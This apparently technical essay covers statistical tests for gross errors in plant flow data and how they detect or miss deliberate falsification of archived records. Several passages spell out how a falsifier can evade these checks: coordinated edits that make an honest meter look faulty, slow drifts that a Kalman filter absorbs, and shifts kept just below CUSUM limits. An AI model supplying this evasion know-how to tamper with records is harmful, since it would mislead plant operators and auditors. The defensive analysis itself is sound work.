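*Generalized likelihood ratio method for gross error identification* (Narasimhan and Mah, 1987) describes a test that detects a gross error, identifies it and estimates its size. The test starts with a list of possible errors, each with a signature f, the pattern of residuals that one unit of the error would cause. With the flowsheet's balances in the order splitter, heater, bypass, mixer, raising tag 2 by 1 kg/s has the signature (−1, 1, 0, 0). A leak of 1 kg/s from the heater has the signature (0, 1, 0, 0), because more enters the heater than leaves it.

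For each explanation, the test compares how probable the residuals are with and without the error, choosing the size of error that fits best. Twice the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is

T = (fᵀV⁻¹r)² / (fᵀV⁻¹f),

and the best-fitting size is

b̂ = fᵀV⁻¹r / fᵀV⁻¹f.

In genuine data, each T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The analyst compares the largest T with a threshold corrected for the number of explanations. For a false value in a single tag, T is the square of the measurement statistic, so the two tests are equivalent when the list contains only tags. Using T is better only when the list also includes other kinds of explanations.

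The flowsheet has six possible false tags and four possible leaks, but a splitter leak has the same signature as a high reading in tag 1, and a mixer leak has the same signature as a low reading in tag 6. That leaves eight distinct explanations, which gives a threshold of 7.44. In the worked case, a false tag 2 has the highest T, 16.7, with an estimated size of exactly 5 kg/s. A heater leak is second, with a T of 6.25 and an estimated size of 2.5 kg/s, and a false tag 4 is third, with a T of 4.17.

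Including leaks helps with screening because a leak can unbalance a segment even when no one has falsified the data. If a leak fits the residuals as well as a false tag does, the next step is to check the maintenance records.

### Combinations of balances

Principal component tests look for unusual combinations of residuals. Tong and Crowe (1995) proposed them in *Detection of gross erros in data reconciliation by principal component analysis*. The analyst first factorises the residuals' covariance matrix as V = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are its eigenvectors, each of which defines a weighted combination of residuals, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances of those combinations. The scores are

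p = Λ^(−½)Uᵀr.

In genuine data, the scores are independent standard normal variables, so the analyst can test each against a Šidák threshold, which is 2.49 for four scores. The four squared scores sum to the global statistic γ.

One of the flowsheet's four combinations, the heater's residual minus the bypass's residual, is simple enough to check by hand. The two residuals share no meters and each has a variance of 2, so their difference has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 kg/s. In the worked case the difference is 5 kg/s, which gives a score of 2.50. The other three scores are 2.32, 2.04 and 0.92 in magnitude. The test therefore only just detects the false tag, and would have missed a change of 4.9 kg/s. It is weak here because the false tag's effect is spread over several scores.

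The reverse is true if the falsification matches one of the combinations. Suppose a falsifier raises tag 2 by 3 kg/s and lowers tag 3 by 3 kg/s to show more flow going to the heater. The splitter balance still closes. The heater's residual is +3 kg/s and the bypass's is −3 kg/s, and neither is unusual alone. But the difference between them is 6 kg/s, or three standard deviations, and all the evidence is in that one score.

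The next table gives the largest statistic from each test for three falsifications, again without noise. Values above the threshold are in bold.

| Test | Threshold | Tag 2 up by 5 | Tag 1 up by 4 | Tag 2 up by 3, tag 3 down by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 9.49 | **16.7** | **10.7** | 9.0 |
| Nodal | 2.49 | **3.54** | 2.31 | 2.12 |
| Measurement | 2.63 | **4.08** | **3.27** | 1.84 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.44 | **16.7** | **10.7** | 3.4 |
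| Principal component | 2.49 | **2.50** | **2.63** | **3.00** |

The measurement and likelihood ratio tests do badly on the last falsification because both look for a single error, and no single error explains the residuals well.

### How large a false value has to be

Suppose someone raises one tag by b standard deviations. Every standard deviation in the flowsheet is 1 kg/s, so b is also the change in kg/s. If e is the vector of random errors and a is the tag's column in A, the residuals are

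r = Ae + ba.

Substituting this into γ and taking the average gives three terms. The first involves only random error and averages 4, the number of balances. The second is proportional to the average random error, which is zero. The third is b²aᵀV⁻¹a. For tag 2, a is (−1, 1, 0, 0) and V⁻¹a is (−1/6, 1/2, 0, 1/6), so aᵀV⁻¹a = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The expected value is therefore

E(γ) = 4 + (2/3)b².

The factor is 2/3 for all six tags. If the meter errors are independent, it equals one minus the ratio of the reconciled flow's variance to the meter's variance. It therefore depends on how precisely the tag's flow can be calculated from the other meters, and it is zero for a non-redundant tag.

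With noise included, γ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of detection in one snapshot. The last column uses the measurement test with its threshold of 2.63.

| Change, b | Expected global statistic | Global test raises an alarm | Measurement test flags the false tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 22% | 16% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 14.7 | 75% | 74% |
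| 5 | 20.7 | 92% | 93% |
| 6 | 28.0 | 99% | 99% |

The global test would miss the 5 kg/s change in about one snapshot in 13, even though that change looked decisive without noise. It would miss a change of 2 kg/s, about 3% of the flow in stream 2, in almost four out of five. A single snapshot is therefore a weak screen for small falsifications, which could still affect a soft sensor or an optimiser, so the analyst has to average over longer periods.

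### Published comparisons

Researchers disagree about which test is best. In *Studies in Data Reconciliation Using Principal Component Analysis*, Tong (1995) reports that principal component tests are sharper at detecting gross errors, and have substantially greater power to identify them correctly, than the tests then in use. Tong also finds that tests of individual residuals and the maximum power test, which is the optimal form of the measurement test, can be quite poor at detecting gross errors. The flowsheet results support this for the paired change to tags 2 and 3, but not for the single false tag, where the measurement test had a much wider margin. The two positions are compatible because the optimality result that Tamhane and Mah cite applies only to a single gross error. Tong's case may be more relevant to falsification, because a falsifier has reason to change several tags together.

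Most comparisons use simulated errors because the researcher then knows which readings are false. Serth and Heenan (1986), in *Gross error detection and data reconciliation in steam‐metering systems*, simulated errors in an industrial steam-metering system to compare several new algorithms with existing ones. Tamhane and Mah describe a simulation study of the measurement test that varied the size and location of the error, the precision of the meters, the size of the network and the balances. No adversary chose the errors in these simulations, so their detection rates are probably higher than the rates for deliberate falsification would be.

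Tamhane and Mah's most detailed comparison is a worked example of an ammonia plant that recycles unreacted gas. The plant has eight measured flows, 13 unmeasured quantities and 17 balances, which leaves four balances after eliminating the unmeasured quantities. The global statistic was 15.78, above the threshold of 9.49. The measurement statistics were 3.92 for each of two hydrogen flows and 3.18 for the nitrogen feed, all significant at the 5% level. The largest nodal statistic, 2.22, was not significant at that level.

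They then left out three balances, which required the purge stream to contain the same fraction of each gas, so only one usable balance remained. The global statistic fell to 0.08 and every test passed, although the measurements had not changed. But the reconciled flow of hydrogen in the purge was −4.18 mol/s, which is impossible. Analysts should therefore also check reconciled values against physical limits, and treat a pass based on very few balances as weak evidence.

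### Tests with energy balances

The thresholds are only approximate when a balance multiplies two measured quantities. Suppose streams 4, 5 and 6 in the flowsheet are at 80°C, 20°C and 58.4°C, and the liquid's specific heat is constant. Dividing the mixer's energy balance by the specific heat gives a residual of

F₄T₄ + F₅T₅ − F₆T₆,

where F is flow and T is temperature. For small errors, the analyst can replace this with a linear approximation, using its partial derivatives as an extra row of A. If the thermometers have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the residual has a standard deviation of about 119 kg·°C/s. Raising tag 4 by 5 kg/s changes the residual by 400, or 3.4 standard deviations.

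The same change gives a smaller signal in the mixer's mass balance, 2.9 standard deviations. But the two residuals use the same three flow meters and have a correlation of about 0.77, so they are not independent evidence, and V has to include their covariance.

Tamhane and Mah wrote that the statistical properties of the tests needed much more theoretical work for nonlinear balances. They also questioned estimating an unknown coefficient from the data and then treating it as exact, as their own ammonia example does with the fraction of gas purged. Setting the threshold from simulations of genuine data with realistic flow and temperature errors avoids relying on the approximation.

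### Running several tests together

Because different tests miss different falsifications, it makes sense to run more than one. Running each at the 5% level would raise the overall false alarm rate, so the analyst should divide the 5% among them. For the flowsheet, a good combination is the global, measurement and principal component tests at 1.67% each, which raises their thresholds to 12.1, 2.99 and 2.86 respectively.

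Without noise, this combination still detects all three falsifications in the earlier comparison. The global and measurement tests both detect the change to tag 2, only the measurement test detects the change to tag 1, and only the principal component test detects the paired change to tags 2 and 3. The analyst should choose the tests and their thresholds before looking at the segment, because picking the test with the most striking result afterwards would invalidate the stated false alarm rate.

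## Working out which record is false

When one of these tests raises an alarm, the recorded values and the balances can't all be right. Working out which tag is false, called identification, is harder than detecting the problem because several explanations may fit the same residuals.

A simple way to try is to delete a suspect tag, treat its stream as unmeasured and recalculate the global statistic. If the tag was false, the statistic should fall sharply. Tamhane and Mah do this for their unit with two streams entering and two leaving:

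| Measurements deleted | Global statistic | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 7.81 |
| 1 | 7.30 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 8.44 | 5.99 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.15 | 3.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 3.84 |

Deleting either measurement 2 or measurement 3 alone lets the data pass the test, while deleting measurement 1 barely helps. Yet of the six possible pairs, deleting 1 and 3 gives the lowest statistic. An analyst who chose the best-fitting pair would discard measurement 1, which looks sound, and keep measurement 2, the strongest suspect. Tamhane and Mah therefore describe deleting measurements one at a time, then testing in groups only those whose deletion made a clear difference. They leave the final decision to the process engineer.

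### Three strategies for several false tags

Suppose a falsifier raises tag 2 by 8 kg/s and tag 3 by 4 kg/s, so the flowsheet's record is 100, 72, 40, 64, 36, 100. Without noise, the measurement statistics are 7.35 for tag 2 and 4.90 for tag 3, both above the threshold of 2.63.

Serial elimination repeats the deletion step. The analyst deletes the tag with the largest statistic, combines the balances so that its stream cancels, and tests the remaining tags. This continues until the tags pass or no balance is left to test. Here, the analyst deletes tag 2 first. The global statistic on the three remaining balances is 10.0, above the threshold of 7.81, and tag 3 has the largest measurement statistic. Once tag 3 is deleted, the last two balances close exactly and give the correct flows of 64 and 36 kg/s for streams 2 and 3.

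Serial elimination reduces redundancy. Streams 4 and 5 now appear in the balances only as a sum, so if one of their tags were also false, the analyst could not tell which. Bagajewicz reports that serial elimination dominated commercial software, including Datacon and Sigmafine, and considers the software's handling of gross errors inadequate. The method also doesn't address leaks.

Serial compensation, which Narasimhan and Mah proposed with their likelihood ratio test, keeps the suspect tag but subtracts the estimated error from it. The analyst finds the explanation with the largest T, corrects the record by the best-fitting size, and tests again. Here the estimated error in tag 2 is 9 kg/s instead of 8, because it includes part of tag 3's error. After that correction, the estimate for tag 3 is 3.75 kg/s instead of 4. The record then passes, although tag 2 is still wrong by 1 kg/s. The method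 can handle leaks, but each estimate depends on the ones before it. Bagajewicz describes it as relatively efficient only with a single gross error.

Collective compensation estimates all the sizes together. If the columns of a matrix F are the signatures of the suspected errors, the estimates are

b̂ = (FᵀV⁻¹F)⁻¹FᵀV⁻¹r.

With tags 2 and 3 as the suspects, this gives exactly 8 and 4 kg/s. The analyst still needs a way to choose the suspects. SICC, a method that Bagajewicz rates as efficient, adds them one at a time using a statistical test and re-estimates all the error sizes after each addition. Estimating sizes uses up redundancy just as deletion does, so estimating two from four residuals leaves only two independent checks.

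### Equivalent sets

The formula for collective compensation fails if the matrix FᵀV⁻¹F has no inverse. This happens when different combinations of the suspected errors would leave the same residuals. Bagajewicz and Jiang call such combinations equivalent sets. If δ and δ′ are two vectors of errors in the tags, they are equivalent when

Aδ = Aδ′.

The difference between them, δ − δ′, must therefore satisfy all the balances itself.

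The easiest way to find equivalent sets is to look for loops. The analyst draws the flowsheet as a network and adds a node, the environment, for everything outside the plant. Stream 1 comes from the environment and stream 6 returns to it, so streams 1, 2, 4 and 6 form a loop. Streams 1, 3, 5 and 6 form another. Streams 2, 4, 5 and 3 form a third, which runs against the flow in streams 5 and 3. Adding the same amount to every tag around a loop, or subtracting it where the loop runs against the flow, leaves every residual unchanged.

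Suppose a falsifier raises tags 1, 2 and 4 by 7, 5 and 3 kg/s. Subtracting 7, 5 or 3 from all four errors in the loop gives three other explanations of the same record:

| Explanation | Error in tag 1 | Error in tag 2 | Error in tag 4 | Error in tag 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the falsifier did | +7 | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Subtract 7 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −7 |
| Subtract 5 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Subtract 3 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −3 |

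Each explanation requires three false tags and fits the residuals perfectly. If all four tags are listed as suspects, the sizes of their errors can't be determined, and Bagajewicz's remedy is to remove one from the list. The sizes can then be calculated, but whichever tag the analyst removes, the result is only one of several equivalent sets.

Bagajewicz gives an example of a shorter loop, formed by three streams whose meters read 18, 4 and 7. Biases of −2 and +1 in the second and third meters explain the data exactly as well as −1 and −3 in the first and second, or +2 and +3 in the first and third. He advises giving the user the whole loop and stating that any two of its three meters could be at fault. Mei (2009), in *Detecting Gross Errors for Steady State Systems*, likewise holds that no algorithm can identify gross errors exactly in practice, and proposes also identifying the most likely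 alternatives.

Leaks belong to equivalent sets too. Bagajewicz shows that a leak is equivalent to errors of equal size in the streams that connect the leaking unit to the environment. If the flowsheet's heater leaks 6 kg/s, an unfalsified record might be 100, 64, 36, 58, 36, 94. The same record would result without a leak if the true feed was 94 kg/s and someone had raised tags 1 and 2 by 6 kg/s, or if the true feed was 100 kg/s and someone had lowered tags 4 and 6 by 6 kg/s. A falsifier could therefore pass off two false tags as a leak, although an inspection of the heater from that time might show there was none.

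### When the honest meter looks faulty

The three false tags in the table above had errors of different sizes, so every equivalent explanation also needed three false tags. If the errors are equal, one subtraction cancels all three and leaves a single error in the fourth tag. Bagajewicz calls this a degenerate case, in which the true number of gross errors is larger than the number identified. He considers such cases less likely because they generally need errors of the same size. This is reasonable for faults, but someone who wants to show 5 kg/s more going through the heater would naturally add 5 kg/s to each tag along the way.

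Suppose a falsifier adds 5 kg/s to tags 1, 2 and 4 and leaves tag 6 alone, perhaps because it records a sales meter whose readings the customer also keeps. The splitter, heater and bypass balances close, and only the mixer has a residual, of +5 kg/s. The same residuals would appear if meter 6 read 5 kg/s too low and every other meter was right.

| Stream | True flow | Recorded | Measurement statistic | Accepted after deleting tag 6 |
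|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 2.04 | 105 |
| 2 | 64 | 69 | 1.02 | 69 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 1.02 | 36 |
| 4 | 64 | 69 | 1.02 | 69 |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | 1.02 | 36 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | −4.08 | 105 (calculated) |

Only tag 6 is beyond the threshold of 2.63, and it has not been falsified. Deleting it reduces the global statistic from 16.7 to zero, so serial elimination stops and accepts the three false tags. Both kinds of compensation would instead add 5 kg/s to tag 6, with the same result. Either way, the analyst's correction turns the record into a balance-preserving falsification.

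Even with random noise, the residuals have the same distribution as those from a single error of five standard deviations. The measurement test would therefore wrongly flag tag 6 in about 93% of snapshots, and more data would only increase confidence in that result.

The changes don't have to match exactly either. If the falsifier raised tags 1, 2 and 4 by 6, 5 and 4 kg/s, tag 6 would still have the largest statistic, at 4.29. Tag 1 would also be over the threshold, at 3.06, but deleting tag 6 would reduce the global statistic to 1.6, well below its threshold of 7.81, so the analyst would have no reason to continue.

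### Why fewer errors seem more likely

When explanations are equivalent, most methods choose the one with the fewest gross errors. *An Improved MILP Method for Data Rectifications with Gross Error Candidates* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2008) writes this preference explicitly into its optimisation. Each tag has a yes-or-no variable for whether it contains a gross error, and each "yes" adds a penalty to the quantity being minimised. With equal penalties, blaming tag 6 adds one penalty and blaming tags 1, 2 and 4 adds three, so the method would choose tag 6.

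The justification is that faults are independent. Li and colleagues give an example in which three streams each have a 0.2 probability of a gross error and a fourth has a probability of 0.1. The probability that the first three are all wrong is 0.2³, or 0.008, so the error is more likely to be in the fourth, even though its meter is the most reliable.

In the flowsheet, if each meter is faulty in 1% of segments, a fault in meter 6 is about 10,000 times as likely as simultaneous faults in meters 1, 2 and 4. Those three faults would also have to be about the same size. But a falsifier who edits one tag can easily edit the other two, so the edits aren't independent and their probabilities can't be multiplied. If someone has made this coordinated change in even one segment in 1,000, a fault in meter 6 is only about ten times as likely. In an archive the analyst already has reason to distrust,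 falsification could be the more likely explanation.

Li and colleagues also use each meter's past failures to set its penalty and to choose among equivalent sets. They tested this on a simulated steam-metering system with 28 flows. The simulated errors had random signs and ranged from 12.5% to 62.5% of the true flow, or 5 to 25 standard deviations. The two measures are overall power, which is the fraction of these errors that the method correctly identified, and the average number of sound tags it wrongly flagged per trial. Each result comes from 100 trials.

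| False tags | Overall power, none failure-prone | Overall power, all failure-prone | Wrongly identified, none failure-prone | Wrongly identified, all failure-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

Failure history clearly helps if the false tags belong to meters with a bad record. Otherwise the method missed 30% to 39% of the errors, even though all were large and uncoordinated. A falsifier has no reason to prefer unreliable meters, and one who has seen the maintenance log could choose a set of changes equivalent to a fault in a meter known for breaking down.

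A different statistical test could not choose between equivalent sets, because all such tests start from the same residuals. This limit also applies to principal component methods. Bagajewicz writes that enthusiasts often told him these methods detect gross errors better, and he considers the claim worth exploring.

### Robust estimators

Robust estimators such as Hampel's might be better suited to a record with several large errors. A common measure of their resistance to such errors is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad reading can do this to a mean, but about half the readings must be bad to do it to a median. Özyurt and Pike note that the breakdown point of weighted least squares, the usual method of reconciliation, is close to zero.

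A high breakdown point helps most when the bad values are scattered. Llanos, Sánchez and Maronna (2017), in *Classification of Systematic Measurement Errors Within the Framework of Robust Data Reconciliation*, tested five robust estimators on a simulated network with seven streams, using a moving window of 20 readings. The mean square error was about 0.031 with random error alone and 0.036 with isolated outliers of ten standard deviations added. It rose to 0.51 when a similar number of bad values instead formed biases and drifts, each lasting 100 readings. All five estimators gave almost identical results. A persistent error eventually fills the whole window, leaving no good readings of that tag for the estimator to use.

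Their remedy is to treat a meter as faulty after four consecutive readings fail a robust version of the measurement test. The method then replaces the meter's readings with values based on the last good estimate, and later corrects the readings themselves if the error turns out to be a constant bias. This suits a broken sensor, but in the coordinated case tag 6 has the largest statistic and would probably be flagged first.

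In the coordinated case, robust estimation across the six tags is less accurate than least squares. Hampel's function adds a penalty of about 4.5 for one error of five standard deviations, so the total penalty is about 4.5 for accepting the false tags and rejecting tag 6, and about 13.5 for the true flows. The robust fit that rejects tag 6 estimates streams 1 and 6 at 104.87 kg/s. Least squares gives 103.33 kg/s, which is closer to the true value of 100 kg/s.

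A robust fit can fail even when only a minority of tags are false. If someone changes tags 2 and 3 to 70 and 30 kg/s, the two tags before the heater and bypass disagree with the two after them, which still read 64 and 36. Both pairs add up to 100, so the balances can't be used to tell which pair is false. In general, the number of false tags that can be identified depends on the redundancy of the plant's meters, which depends on the loops in its flowsheet.

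### Evidence that can separate the explanations

To choose between equivalent sets, the analyst needs information that the balances in use do not contain. Physical limits are one source. In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant, the hydrogen flows in the feed and leaving the separator had identical measurement statistics, and deleting either measurement reduced the global statistic to 0.29. But deleting the separator measurement made the reconciled hydrogen flows in five streams negative, which is impossible. Deleting the feed measurement gave reasonable values everywhere, so the feed measurement was more likely to be wrong.

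An energy balance can also help. In the coordinated case, at least four simple explanations leave the same mass balance residuals. With stream 4 at 80°C and stream 5 at 20°C, they predict different temperatures for the mixed stream:

| Explanation | True flows, streams 1 to 6 (kg/s) | Predicted temperature of stream 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Meter 6 reads 5 too low | 105, 69, 36, 69, 36, 105 | 59.4°C |
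| The mixer leaks 5 | 105, 69, 36, 69, 36, 100 | 59.4°C |
| Tags 1, 2 and 4 are 5 too high | 100, 64, 36, 64, 36, 100 | 58.4°C |
| Tags 1, 3 and 5 are 5 too high | 100, 69, 31, 69, 31, 100 | 61.4°C |

A recorded temperature of 58.4°C would support the true explanation. One snapshot isn't enough to show which explanation is true, because the thermometer readings have a standard deviation of 0.5°C and the flows are uncertain too. An average over many snapshots could be enough, provided that no thermometer has a constant offset of around 1°C and the falsifier has not changed the temperatures as well.

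Timing helps if the segment includes the start of the discrepancy. Suppose tags 1, 2 and 4 all rise by 5 kg/s at 14:00 while tag 6 stays at 100. If meter 6 is faulty, the real flow must have risen by 5 kg/s just as the meter began to read 5 kg/s too low. A frozen meter could cause this, but its readings would normally stop showing random scatter. If tag 6 still has its usual scatter, a coordinated change to the other three tags becomes much more plausible.

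Without evidence of this kind, the analyst should record all the equivalent explanations. In the coordinated case, every tag in the flowsheet is false in at least one of the table's four explanations, so the analyst would not be justified in deleting tag 6 and clearing the other five.

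## Slow falsification and changing operation

The tests so far treat each snapshot separately and assume the plant is steady. A falsifier can avoid them by editing records from a start-up or load change, which the analyst has excluded, or by changing a tag's values so slightly that no single snapshot looks unusual.

A learned controller needs data from periods of changing operation, because steady data contain little about how a plant responds when someone moves a valve. But the steady-state tests don't work on these periods. Narasimhan, El-Farra and Ellis (2023), in *A reachable set-based scheme for the detection of false data injection cyberattacks*, warn that detectors tuned for steady operation may raise false alarms during start-ups and set-point changes. They instead calculate every value that an unfalsified process could reach at each time step from a known starting condition, given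 limits on disturbances and measurement noise, and raise an alarm only when a reading falls outside that range. Genuine data never trigger an alarm if the model and the limits are right, but a falsification that stays inside the range goes undetected.

A change of operation can also expose a previously hidden falsification. Aartman (2024), in *Cyber-Attack Detection*, used data from a Dutch water company to model a drinking-water reservoir, then simulated attacks on it, some of which replayed earlier genuine readings. The detector found every attack, but it found some that began while the reservoir was draining only once the reservoir was refilling. An analyst who had excluded the refilling periods would have missed those attacks.

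### Adding inventory to the balances

Suppose a feed tank upstream of the flowsheet holds water and has an area of 500 m². Stream 0 fills it and stream 1 drains it. During a load increase, stream 0 rises from 100 to 106 kg/s while stream 1 stays at 100 kg/s for another hour. A steady-state balance around the tank has a residual of 6 kg/s, although both meters are right. By the end of the hour, the tank holds an extra 21.6 m³ of water and its level has risen by 4.3 cm.

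A dynamic balance includes this stored material:

M(k+1) = M(k) + Δt[F₀(k) − F₁(k)].

M(k) is the mass in the tank at the start of interval k, F₀(k) and F₁(k) are the average flows during the interval, and Δt is the interval's length in seconds. An energy balance needs a similar term for stored heat.

Plants have been slow to adopt dynamic reconciliation. In the early 2000s, Bagajewicz described it as "still eluding engineering practice". Software companies said it needed too much computation and doubted that nonlinear models would be robust. Bagajewicz thought better handling of gross errors was more urgent. For thermal power plants, Guo, Liu and Li (2017) report in *Data processing of thermal power plants based on dynamic data reconciliation* that engineers often simplify the nonlinear problem by solving it over a moving time window.

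### Stacking the time steps

The method that Reibelt and colleagues propose, direct discrete dynamic data reconciliation or D4R, turns a dynamic problem into the form Ax = 0 used for the steady flowsheet. It treats the same tag at different times as separate variables and puts them all in one long list. Each time step then adds its own rows to the matrix. For two hours of the feed tank, the matrix is:

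| | M(1) | F₀(1) | F₁(1) | M(2) | F₀(2) | F₁(2) | M(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 1 | 3,600 | −3,600 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hour 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3,600 | −3,600 | −1 |

Static relations, such as the balance around the splitter, get their own rows at each time step. A full day of hourly data for the tank and the flowsheet would have 193 measured values and 120 balances. The reconciliation formula and the tests stay the same. Reibelt and colleagues use the global test, the measurement test and a test that compares the residuals with the pattern each possible error would cause.

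Those patterns now extend over time, which helps with identification. If a single level reading is 1 cm too high, the tank appears to hold an extra 5,000 kg, so the residual is −5,000 kg in the hour before the reading and +5,000 kg in the hour after. If someone has raised tag 0 by 1 kg/s, the residual is +3,600 kg in every hour. However, a level gauge that drifts down by 7.2 mm an hour would also produce +3,600 kg every hour, so some equivalent sets remain.

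A longer window reduces random error but takes more computation. An archive screen has no deadline, so it could use a window of a day or a week. The estimate for 10:00 can then use readings from 11:00 as well as 09:00. Bagajewicz calls this smoothing, as opposed to filtering, which uses only data up to the moment being estimated.

### Why a Kalman filter can absorb a slow error

The Kalman filter is the best-known filtering method. At each time step, it predicts the next values from a model of the plant, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new readings. How far it moves the prediction depends on a factor called the gain. In a simulation by Reibelt and colleagues, the filter's estimates followed a slowly growing error, so the difference between the estimates and the readings kept fluctuating around zero. With D4R, the difference grew along with the error.

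For example, suppose a simplified filter on tag 2 predicts that the flow will stay the same, has a gain of 0.2, and receives a reading each hour. A falsifier raises tag 2 by a further 0.05 kg/s every hour. The filter's estimate falls further behind until the reading is 0.25 kg/s above the prediction. The hourly correction is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 kg/s, which matches the hourly increase, so the difference stops growing. After 100 hours, tag 2 is 5 kg/s too high and the heater balance has a residual of 5 kg/s, but the reading is still only 0.25 kg/s above the filter's prediction.

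This weakness depends on which measurements the filter can compare. If it treated tags 2 and 4 as equally reliable readings of the same flow, its estimate would be about midway between them. After 100 hours, tag 2 would be about 2.5 kg/s above the estimate and tag 4 about 2.5 kg/s below it, differences that a test could detect. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust Kalman filters with few cross-checks, but not all Kalman filters.

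Engineers sometimes build in this kind of absorption on purpose. The recorded volume in the Dutch reservoir rose slowly even when no water was flowing in or out. Aartman considered backflow from the pipes and an uneven water surface, found neither explanation convincing, and suspected the sensor. The filter assumes that measurement noise averages to zero, so Aartman added the drift as an extra unknown to estimate. This is a sensible way to handle a drifting sensor, but it could also absorb a slow falsification of the volume tag.

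Reibelt and colleagues compared D4R with five older methods, including the Kalman filter:

| Method | How it handles time | Weakness for finding false values |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Predicts, then corrects with a gain that it updates at each step | Can follow a slowly growing error |
| Dynamic data reconciliation | Predicts, then corrects with a fixed gain | Trusts input values, so it can't find errors in them |
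| Two-step averaging | Averages the results from neighbouring time steps | The averaged values no longer satisfy the balances |
| Polynomial series | Fits a polynomial to each tag before reconciling | The fit distorts the data and can mask errors |
| Difference variables | Reconciles only the changes between two time steps | Random error obscures gross errors more than in D4R |

They conclude that D4R outperforms the other methods and is ready for use against cyberattacks, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. They compared the methods by their properties and by plots of one variable from two small linear systems, without detection rates or a test on a real plant. They have not yet investigated nonlinear systems.

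D4R also assumes that the model is exact, so a wrong tank area or an unrecorded drain would look like a gross error. A Kalman filter tolerates an imprecise model much better, for the same reason that it can absorb a false value. Before relying on D4R, an analyst should add known falsifications to data from a verified period and check that D4R finds them without flagging the genuine records.

### Averaging a small bias

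Someone who raises tag 2 by 0.5 kg/s, or half a standard deviation, is almost invisible in a single snapshot. The global test would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for genuine data. But the bias has the same sign in every snapshot, while random errors partly cancel. Averaging n independent snapshots divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n, so the expected global statistic becomes

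E(γ) = 4 + (2/3)nb².

With b = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 20.7, and the probability of detection is 92%, both the same as for a change of five standard deviations in one snapshot. A live detector would have to wait for the 100 snapshots, but an archive already contains them.

The calculation requires independent errors, but an error in one archived reading often persists into the next. Slow temperature effects and interpolation by the historian can both cause this autocorrelation. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further step, the average of 100 readings is only about as precise as the average of six independent ones. A bias of 0.5 standard deviations then gives a signal of about 1.2 standard deviations instead of 5, and restoring the full signal would take about 1,900 readings.

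Ignoring autocorrelation also causes false alarms. With the same correlation, a test on averages of 100 readings that assumed independence would flag about 64% of genuine averages at the 5% level. A simple remedy is to calculate a balance for each hour or day, then estimate the standard deviation directly from the spread of these longer averages in a verified period. The analyst should check that successive averages are nearly uncorrelated, and use a longer averaging period if they are not.

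### Cumulative sums

Averaging works best if the window matches the falsification. If the 0.5 kg/s change lasts for 100 independent readings but the analyst averages 1,000, the signal falls from 5 standard deviations to 1.6. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose the window in advance. At each time t, it is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the balance residual minus its usual value, divided by its usual standard deviation. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero, so ordinary scatter doesn't build up. An alarm occurs when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum detects negative shifts.

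Spindler and Vanrolleghem (2012), in *Dynamic mass balancing for wastewater treatment data quality control using CUSUM charts*, applied CUSUM charts to archived daily balances. They set k to half the shift they wanted to detect, then chose h so that genuine data would raise a false alarm once every 370 readings on average. For a shift of half a standard deviation, k is 0.25 and h is 8.01. Without noise, such a shift raises the sum by 0.25 per reading, so the sum passes h at the 33rd reading.

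The chart also gives approximate dates. The shift started roughly where the rising slope begins. In a simulated series where the shift lasted from reading 41 to reading 90, Spindler and Vanrolleghem placed it between readings 45 and 100.

They then examined a year of flow data from a large treatment plant. The balance around its anaerobic digester had an average error of only −5.3%, which looked acceptable, but the standard deviation of the daily errors was 53% of the inflow. They chose a more sensitive chart, with k at 0.15 and h at 11.0, designed to detect a shift of about 16% of the inflow. It showed an average error of −28% over almost a third of the year. The rest of the data had masked this error in the yearly average. Staff pointed to a faulty flow meter on the digester's outlet, and substituting data from another meter reduced the average error to 0.2%. A falsification of the same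 size and duration would have looked the same on the chart.

Spindler and Vanrolleghem note that slow detection matters less in historical data, so k and h can be chosen by trial and error. This is reasonable when looking for faulty meters, since staff can check each suspect. For deciding whether a segment is falsified, it is better to tune the chart on a verified period and, as with the choice of tests, fix the settings before looking at the segment.

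### How much a careful falsifier can still hide

A falsifier who knows the settings can keep the cumulative sum just below its limit. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the physical model, the test and the threshold. Since such an attacker always escapes detection, they measure how much damage the attacker can do without raising an alarm. They found that most earlier work tested each reading separately, which lets the attacker do more damage undetected.

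They demonstrated the difference on a room-sized water treatment testbed. The attacker made the recorded level in a tank rise more slowly than the real level, so that the tank would overflow before the controller closed the inlet. With single-reading tests, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. A cumulative test could prevent an overflow with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. But in a separate attack on the water's acidity, no test could keep the pH above the danger level indefinitely, and the better models only made the attack take longer.

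The same limit is easy to calculate for an archive. The cumulative sum after n readings is at least the total of all the shifts minus nk. If it never exceeds h, the average shift is at most

k + h/n.

With k = 0.25, h = 8.01 and 1,000 readings, this limit is 0.26 standard deviations, or about 0.36 kg/s in the heater balance. A nodal test on each snapshot would let a falsifier hold the heater residual just under 2.49 standard deviations, or 3.5 kg/s, indefinitely.

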